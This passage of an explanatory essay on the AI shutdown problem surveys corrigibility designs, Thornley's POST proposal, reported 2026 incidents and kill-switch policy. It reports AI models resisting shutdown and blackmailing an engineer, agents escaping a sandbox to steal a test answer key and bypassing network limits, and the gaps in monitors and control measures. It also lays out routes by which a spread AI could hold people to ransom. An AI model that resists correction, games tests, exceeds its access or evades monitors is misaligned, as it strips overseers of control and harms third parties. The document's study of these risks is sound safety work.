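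Their paper analyses designs that rely on utility indifference, in which the designer adds a compensating term to the system's goal so that being off is always worth exactly as much to the system as staying on. In the example, shutdown would be worth 4 instead of 0. Waiting for permission would yield 4p + 4(1 − p) = 4, the same as acting at once, so the system would have no reason to disable the switch.

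The system would also have no reason to maintain the switch. If repairing the switch lowered the system's utility by even 0.1, the system would do better to leave it broken, so it would fail one of the requirements for corrigibility. The compensation also has to be exact, because at 3 the system still gains by resisting, and at 5 it gains by getting people to press the switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, requires a design to avoid both incentives and to make the system want to keep the switch, even if it can rewrite itself. Turning off a system achieves little if other systems it created keep running, so *Human Control* (2023) counts shutdown as complete only when any subagents have shut down too. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

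A more radical design makes shutdown the system's goal, so that it does useful work as a means of getting shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such a system would act as a tripwire, because if it worked out how to escape human control, it would turn itself off rather than hurt anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that it would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, and that behaving dangerously is one obvious way to do that. *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this problem less serious than it looks.

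### Preferences that ignore lifespan

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to explain why these designs keep failing. Thornley asks for less than full corrigibility. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley includes the last condition because developers might otherwise pass over safe agents and build useful but unsafe ones.

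Thornley proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. A useful agent will usually have one preference or the other. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might discover anywhere from 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. To be good at its job, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the remaining 30 or more, it prefers one of the two lives and so may have a reason to interfere with the button. The problem grows with the agent's patience, which is part of what makes it useful, because the more an agent is willing to give up now for a later gain, the more it will give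 up now to control the button later.

The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. This means that if the agent has no preference between two options, it values them equally, and the slightest improvement to either will make it prefer that one. People's preferences are often incomplete. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

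*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. A POST agent can prefer one life to another of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to turn it off. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip first and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make 2. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A POST agent only compares outcomes in which it survives equally long. Allowing shutdown is better in both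 comparisons, with 1 paperclip against none in a short life and 3 against 2 in a long one. If the agent also refuses to give up paperclips to shift probability between outcomes that it does not rank, it will allow shutdown, even though its goal is still misaligned.

Training a system to have no preference between longer and shorter lifespans has an advantage over the off-switch game, because developers would not need to get the system's goal right. Thornley thinks this lack of preference is simple enough to train reliably, and offers it as a third line of defence in case developers fail both to make a system want what people want and to make it dislike resisting shutdown.

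The argument can fail if there is any lifespan in which resisting shutdown does not leave the agent worse off. For example, an agent might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site was convenient. Having several ways to shut it down would make such an accident much less dangerous. A harder case arises if the agent treats having survived by resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips in the second period instead of 2. Resisting then yields more paperclips in the long life but fewer in the short one, so comparing lifespans one by one no longer settles the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after barely trying would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would barely try. In one version, its chance of survival rises only from 10 to 10.01 per cent. The reply is ingenious, but it makes safety depend on the agent reasoning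 in a rather peculiar way. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that a POST agent treats even a tiny chance of outlasting a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, because it ignores how probable each lifespan is.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can produce this pattern of choices. Small agents collected coins on grids of at most five squares by five, each with a button that delayed shutdown. The training reward fell if an agent kept choosing the same lifespan. Since the agent could not see its earlier choices, its best policy was to choose a lifespan at random and then collect as many coins as that lifespan allowed. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for randomness and about the same for coins collected, relative to the lifespan they had chosen. Their coin scores were 11 to 18 per cent higher than those of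 agents with ordinary training. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96 and 1 on the same two measures. These results are encouraging for the training method, but none of the systems tested was anything like one that could outwit its developers.

The method can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that even if pressing the button would let an agent collect far more coins, a perfect POST agent presses it only half the time, so the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues concede that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they reject that measure because an agent that maximised it would prefer longer lives. Thornley argues that POST agents could still make long-term investments. The loss may be acceptable, though a company two months ahead of its rival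 might decide otherwise.

### How far real systems fit the theory

Thorstad objects to this theory much as to the argument about power. Doomsday requires a system that not only has a reason to avoid shutdown, but keeps resisting when its actions are leading to an existential catastrophe and people have clearly asked it to stop. Thorstad compares a system that has such a reason but still complies to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A shutdown request also suggests that people have seen a danger. A system that gives any serious weight to human welfare should then think a catastrophe more likely, and may well prefer to stop.

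Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about situations that a system never met in training. The theorem assumes that the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Suppose one of those goals makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state that the system can keep returning to produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Under this second goal, staying on is better, provided the system gives enough weight to the future. If there are many such states, the goals that favour shutdown are a small minority. Thorstad answers that trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one.

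That is a good reason to reject the assumption of equal likelihood, but systems can also generalize incorrectly, like the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be. The comparison with the dog is also limited, because it works only if the system cares about what people want. Thorstad is right that imperfect alignment does not imply indifference to human extinction. But for a system that is indifferent, a desperate request to shut down is only a warning that p has fallen.

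According to Thorstad, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported that the model took harmful steps to prevent its shutdown in a fictional scenario, and other researchers who later tested leading models found that sufficiently clear instructions greatly reduced or eliminated resistance. This evidence supports Omohundro's view that a system can resist shutdown without anyone having programmed it to value survival, but it does not show that the models had fixed goals of their own. A system trying to finish its assigned job, like Russell's coffee robot, may stop once someone explains that shutdown takes priority, whereas the paperclip maker in the reworked example would have no such reason to stop.

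These tests also do not show what a system would do when its actions could cause a catastrophe, and most of them used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Good behaviour in future tests would be only partly reassuring, because a capable system with a reason to resist shutdown would also have a reason to appear compliant until it could resist successfully. Developers may be able to stop a system whether or not it accepts shutdown, as long as they still control the computers it runs on.

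## Stopping AI while its developers still hold it

A capable AI model runs on many computers at once, so no single switch can turn it off, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. To stop one, a developer has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, end the job, revoke the system's access to other services and confirm that nothing is still running. OpenAI had trouble with several of these steps in 2026, and its disclosures show how they can fail.

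### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. The test ran in a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have had no internet access. *AI is already too powerful* (2026), a newspaper piece by Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, recounts that the model looked for the answer key online because that was the fastest way to pass. The model escaped the sandbox, took tens of thousands of actions and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers.

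People disagree about how alarming this was. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the test did prompt the models to pursue advanced exploitation. But attacking another company was not part of the test, and the sandbox should have made it impossible. Still, the model's goal was only to get the answers to a test, and a system trying to stay running would be harder to stop.

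### Noticing and deciding

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

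A day would have been plenty of time, but this was an easy test because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what had gone wrong. An experiment in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) has the same limitation. The company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. When OpenAI replayed a small set of these episodes with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those still missed to be minor. A monitor may do much worse on a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

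Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to figures Axios gives from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in some trials and 20 in none. On average, a single trial therefore caught between 23 per cent ((8 + 12 × 0.1)/40) and 47 per cent ((8 + 12 × 0.9)/40) of the attacks. Running the monitor more often would help only with the 12 that it sometimes caught. The nonprofit evaluator METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

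Another weakness of monitors that read a model's reasoning is that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's motives accurately, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An agent's actions can also go unnoticed for weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The agent saw no individual's personal data, but an agent trying to cause harm would have had the same amount of time before it was discovered.

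OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be unavoidable, because people cannot review everything that thousands of agents do. But if developers train a monitoring model much like the system it watches, both may acquire the same wrong goals, and the monitor may fail when the system misbehaves.

OpenAI's rule is that the people who respond to an alarm pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because uncertainty leads to a pause. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a committee with ambiguous evidence of sabotage votes to carry on.

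The rule was about a month old when an incident on 20 September tested it. An agent in training had to identify a blog post's author from a few clues. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it found a gap in the network restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. The monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer was looking at it three minutes later. Yet the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

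Mediafax reports that OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitoring had underrated the severity of some. Some alerts also led to the wrong conclusion, because an agent's failure to get the information it requested counted as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had already reached the outside. A rule that requires a pause unless someone clears the alarm does not help if people can clear a true alarm by mistake.

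OpenAI had also relied on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company said it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second was only partly true.

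### Cutting off the job and checking that nothing is left

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central halt called Control Room in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. Every research job has its own identifier, and before a model produces any output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order. The delay exists only because the software stores each permission briefly before checking again. If Control Room itself breaks down or an attacker disables it, every request is refused until the service is back. OpenAI already applies this automatic refusal to its frontier research and is extending it to the rest.

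This is good engineering, because sabotaging the switch stops the model instead of freeing it. But it shortens only the last part of the delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and responders then have another 30 minutes. Stopping the model adds only 35 seconds to that hour. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started to review the alert.

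The obvious way to save time is to halt the AI without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's monitor can already order a halt through Control Room, and the company says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. But false alarms make this difficult. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent jobs a day, one job in a million is truly dangerous, and the monitor catches every dangerous job but also flags one harmless job in a thousand. It will stop about 100 harmless jobs a day and one dangerous job every ten days, or a thousand false alarms for each real one. Researchers who lose work that often will press for a less sensitive monitor. If people review the alarms instead, they will get used to clearing them.

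Stopping a model's output does not cancel the passwords and permissions it has been using. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios quotes the company as saying that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the operator knows about. OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and some of those agents had used passwords they found exposed online. A developer cannot revoke another organisation's password, so it has to warn the owner. In the Australian case, the warning came 12 weeks after the original access.

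Last, someone has to confirm that the system has stopped. Control Room can block only jobs that request permission, so OpenAI continually looks for models running outside it. The shutdown also has to include any other agents that the system started. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. A drill would reveal forgotten copies and unexpected dependence on AI, but not a system that was only pretending to comply.

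### The kill-switch bills

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this by audit or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

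The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. For a company earning the $500 million minimum, that is about 15 times what the system earns in a day.

Critics object that there is no single thing to switch off. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Supporters answer that the bill does not depend on a universal switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each developer would have to be able to stop its own models and would carry out the order itself. The developer could begin by slowing a model or disabling one capability, and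 it might move services that depend on the model to an earlier version. This answers the objection for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for copies that have spread elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach of Hugging Face began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also wouldn't cover Agent-4, the misaligned system in *AI 2027*, as long as its developer kept it for internal use. Internal systems may be the most dangerous, since they can be more capable than anything on sale and may help build their successors.

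Thierer worries that a legal minimum would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" and that companies would stop improving once they met it. That can happen, and OpenAI's own halt already covers research jobs that the bill leaves out. But companies can abandon voluntary measures when a rival catches up, and they cannot provide the required outside verification themselves.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the congressional term ended.

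In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds largely avoid that problem. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September.

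Members of both houses of the British Parliament wanted the state to have a similar power. One amendment, described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, would have let the government close data centres in an emergency. The government refused on 11 September, before Parliament had voted. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), it said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, found the refusal understandable because, as Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports, a national switch is not workable unless the AI providers and the whole infrastructure take part. The United States is in a stronger position because OpenAI and Anthropic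 are American companies.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Governments could also put the switch in the hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Another 2024 proposal, described in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, would add a small processor to each chip to hold a cryptographic certificate that acts as a licence. A regulator might have to renew the licence periodically, and the chip would stop if the regulator revoked it. The chip could also disable itself if someone tampered with it.

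Control Room uses the same principle in software. In both cases, the machine stops unless it keeps getting permission. With expiring licences, the chip stops without receiving an order, so an AI system could not keep running by blocking one. It would have to forge a licence or alter the hardware.

How quickly this works depends on the length of each licence. A chip with a 30-day licence may keep working for up to 30 days after the regulator decides not to renew it. With one-hour licences, the regulator can stop any chip within an hour, but a fault in the licensing service that lasts longer than that would shut down every data centre that relies on it. The service would also be an attractive target for hackers, and an authoritarian government could use licences to shut down projects it disliked. Chips already in use would keep running without a licence unless their owners replaced or modified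 them. CNAS also says that countries would need to coordinate to ensure that all the most advanced chips have the mechanism.

### Halting development

All these measures are for a system that already exists. A halt would stop developers from building more capable ones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a halt because they think there will be no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they can learn from a misaligned AI only while it is too weak to kill them. The first system strong enough to do so must already be safe, and tests on weaker systems cannot fully establish that. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to that of a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair after launch.

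The events of 2026 give this argument some support, because OpenAI twice learned from an actual escape that its containment was worse than it had believed. But both failures happened while people could still correct them, and each correction made the next escape harder. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether capabilities will increase gradually enough for such lessons to apply to later systems, or jump as suddenly as Sable's did. If the increase is gradual, one would expect developers to achieve reliable shutdown through a series of incidents and repairs.

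OpenAI paused some of its own development twice. In August 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, because of the breach and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking ability. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. After the September incident, the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after cutting those models off from the live internet, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. By then, attacks by OpenAI's own testers had exposed previously unknown software vulnerabilities and configuration errors.

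Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and kept working on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

The company gave something up when it made these decisions, and they show that a leading company will sometimes stop when the evidence is bad enough. The pauses differed from the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares intend because they were brief, the company decided for itself when to resume, and the aim was to continue more safely.

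Even the limited step of cutting off the internet has drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the safety gain would justify this for a company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his comments and describes OpenAI's compromise of letting models in training search a large stored copy of web pages. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the policy.

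### What a halt would cost, and who would go first

A long halt would delay any benefits of advanced AI, especially in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year halt would lead to the deaths of at most about 7.5 per cent of the people now living. Counting only deaths among people now alive, the halt would be justified if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. That threshold is lower if AI would prevent fewer deaths, and much lower still if future generations count. Delay is therefore a strong objection to a long halt that does little for safety, but a weak one if the risk is large and researchers would use the time to reduce it.

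The other main objection is that whoever stops first will lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They signed because a lab that slows down alone would fall behind its competitors. Countries face the same problem, and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that slowing American companies risks giving China an advantage.

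This depends heavily on what the competitors believe. Suppose two labs each value continuing alone at 4, a joint pause at 3, a race at 1 and being left behind at 0. Each does better by continuing, whether its rival pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the joint pause.

Now suppose any development carries a probability r of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Continuing alone is worth 4(1 − r), which is less than 3 once r is above 25 per cent. A lab that believes the risk is that high would rather pause, provided its rival pauses too. If it expects the rival to continue, it still gains by racing, since 1 − r is more than 0. Greater fear of disaster can make both sides want an agreement, but only if each can check that the other is keeping it. Pachocki has written that racing at all costs "seems absurd once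 one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. In this example, a lab that shared this view would still race if it could not check whether its rival had paused.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed such an agreement. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, published by The Next Web, labs would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity.

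Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is a particular problem because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its agents became more dangerous.

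Computing power is easier to check than an AI's abilities, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the risks from advanced AI might justify slowing or stopping progress for decades. Those risks included misalignment, war, misuse and economic upheaval. They designed an international agreement that governments could introduce in stages, and discussed how to locate and monitor existing AI chips, which would let governments check on each other. But better training methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would permit more capable systems every year unless governments kept lowering it or also restricted research into those methods.

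## Stopping an AI that has spread, and what that would cost

People can often simply switch off a dangerous AI that runs on known machines. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the argument that anyone can switch off a dangerous AI assumes that people notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and can stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. A system with copies in many countries could make all three assumptions false.

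A developer can stop an AI that runs on computers it controls. Once copies run elsewhere, no single company or government can shut down all of them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), but the trained model can run on only a few. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a government that deleted every copy it knew of could not prove to other governments that none was left.

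*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, but much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers. Finding every copy could be effectively impossible. If there were 1,000 copies and searchers had an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all would be about 0.004 per cent (0.99 to the power of 1,000). If the chance for each copy were 99.9 per cent, the chance of finding them all would still be only about 37 per cent, and one missed copy might be enough to produce the rest again.

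The alternative to finding every copy is to cut off the networks they all depend on. According to Vox, stopping a rogue AI "might require killing the internet, or large parts of it". Hospitals, banks and food suppliers also use these networks.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts measures against an AI that has spread into three classes by how much they disrupt everyone else. The mildest disrupt at most one data centre. The next class restricts networks and computing more widely, and the most drastic shuts down power and production, which would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Even these measures only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it before they restored the networks, or it could spread again. Replacing the networks and computers altogether would make success nearly certain, but it would prolong the damage.

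### Three last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three of the most drastic measures. The paper comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread or soon will, that threatens an imminent catastrophe, and that can keep running without human maintenance.

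The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The resulting high-altitude electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground, and the aim would be to destroy the hardware that the AI runs on. Nobody knows how well this would work, and the only way to find out is to try it. Buildings weaken the pulse, perhaps data centres especially, so the computers might survive while the power grid failed. The strongest effects cover a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI recovered before people did, the pulse would have destroyed equipment that people needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If the authorities know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut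 the power to that data centre or region.

Shutting down the global internet would aim only to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. But the internet has few if any central points of failure, and many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. Vermeer thinks that disrupting the systems that direct its traffic might be feasible for a time. But a capable AI might find ways around the disruption, because some of those systems exist mainly for human convenience. Physically disconnecting the whole network would take too long to help. A shutdown would also deprive people of much of what they use to run finance, traffic control, public safety and industrial plants. If it worked, they would then have to organise the removal of the AI without the internet.

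The remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would track it down and delete it. Both would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, provided that they stayed under control. Controlling the hunter could be difficult, because it may need as much independence as its target in order to win, and the restrictions that keep it safe could also make it too weak. Its large advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power. Vermeer considers AI tools the most likely of the three options to work, but also highly speculative. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* would reserve them for removing an AI that people have already contained,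 because they cannot immediately cut off its power or networks.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, but doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that existing tools may be unable to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. This conclusion depends on the paper's scope, which excludes local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and anything that needs long negotiation with other countries. The paper is therefore good evidence that one country could not improvise a solution in a crisis, but much weaker evidence about what many countries could do with a plan.

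### An attack with no known attacker

RAND has also used an exercise to explore how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was run four times with different players, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. Each two-hour session simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which had to recommend a response to the president.

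In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and they do not communicate or reveal any motive.

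The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent any Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess could do more harm than the delay, because it might start a war with a country whose help the United States needed.

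The players in the exercise received the answer after a week, but real investigators might wait much longer. OpenAI, for example, took nearly eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian government health portal.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down particular systems, or how doing so would affect the economy. In two of the runs, they discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy machines needed for the recovery. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating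 one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A month later, Vermeer, a co-author of the exercise, expressed doubts about using such weapons.

Many players thought that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, partly because the exercise had the agents spread worldwide before anyone identified them. The exercise recorded only what people recommended, so it cannot show whether their measures would have worked. Its most useful result is the conflict over China, which would arise in any attack that might have come from either a state or an AI.

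### Russell's ransom argument

An AI could also protect itself by making its removal too damaging to carry out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument at a conference in India in November 2026. In his scenario, as Mint reports it, AI systems do something very harmful, such as shutting down American air traffic control for several weeks, and the government tries to take them offline. To prevent this, the systems take over the internet, so that people can stop them only by shutting it down. Russell described this as "holding us to ransom." He put the economic damage from such a shutdown at tens of trillions of dollars, and thought that the breakdown of supply chains could kill thousands of people, perhaps millions.

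In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell gives a newer reason to expect such resistance. He argues that developers now train AI systems to imitate people, who want to stay alive and gain power, and that the systems are likely to acquire the same objectives. Such a system might want to survive for its own sake, and not only to fetch the coffee, as the coffee robot does. In tests, systems that expected an engineer to turn them off went through his email and blackmailed him.

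Imitation alone does not make this outcome certain, because human writing also describes people who retire willingly or die for others, and developers train their models further after the imitation stage. But the ransom works whatever the system's reason for resisting, and a threat may not even be needed to prevent a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system, yet be unable to use them because it has no workable substitute.

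Published estimates of the cost of an internet shutdown are much lower than Russell's. Government Technology's *How much would it cost worldwide to lose the Internet* (2023) cites an estimate of $43 billion for one day without internet worldwide. At that rate, a year would cost about $16 trillion, and losses would reach $20 trillion after about 15 months. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity*, a study for Facebook, estimates that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day per 10 million people. Even if everyone on Earth lived in such a country, the loss would be only about $19 billion a day.

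Russell may have a very long outage in mind, or may be counting knock-on losses that a daily average misses. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a city can manage for a day without digital ordering and payment but may have run out of food and medicine after a month. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that losing digital infrastructure for even a few days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains, or their complete collapse. But nobody has observed a worldwide shutdown, and "thousands or even millions" of deaths is a very wide range.

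### Whether to pay the price

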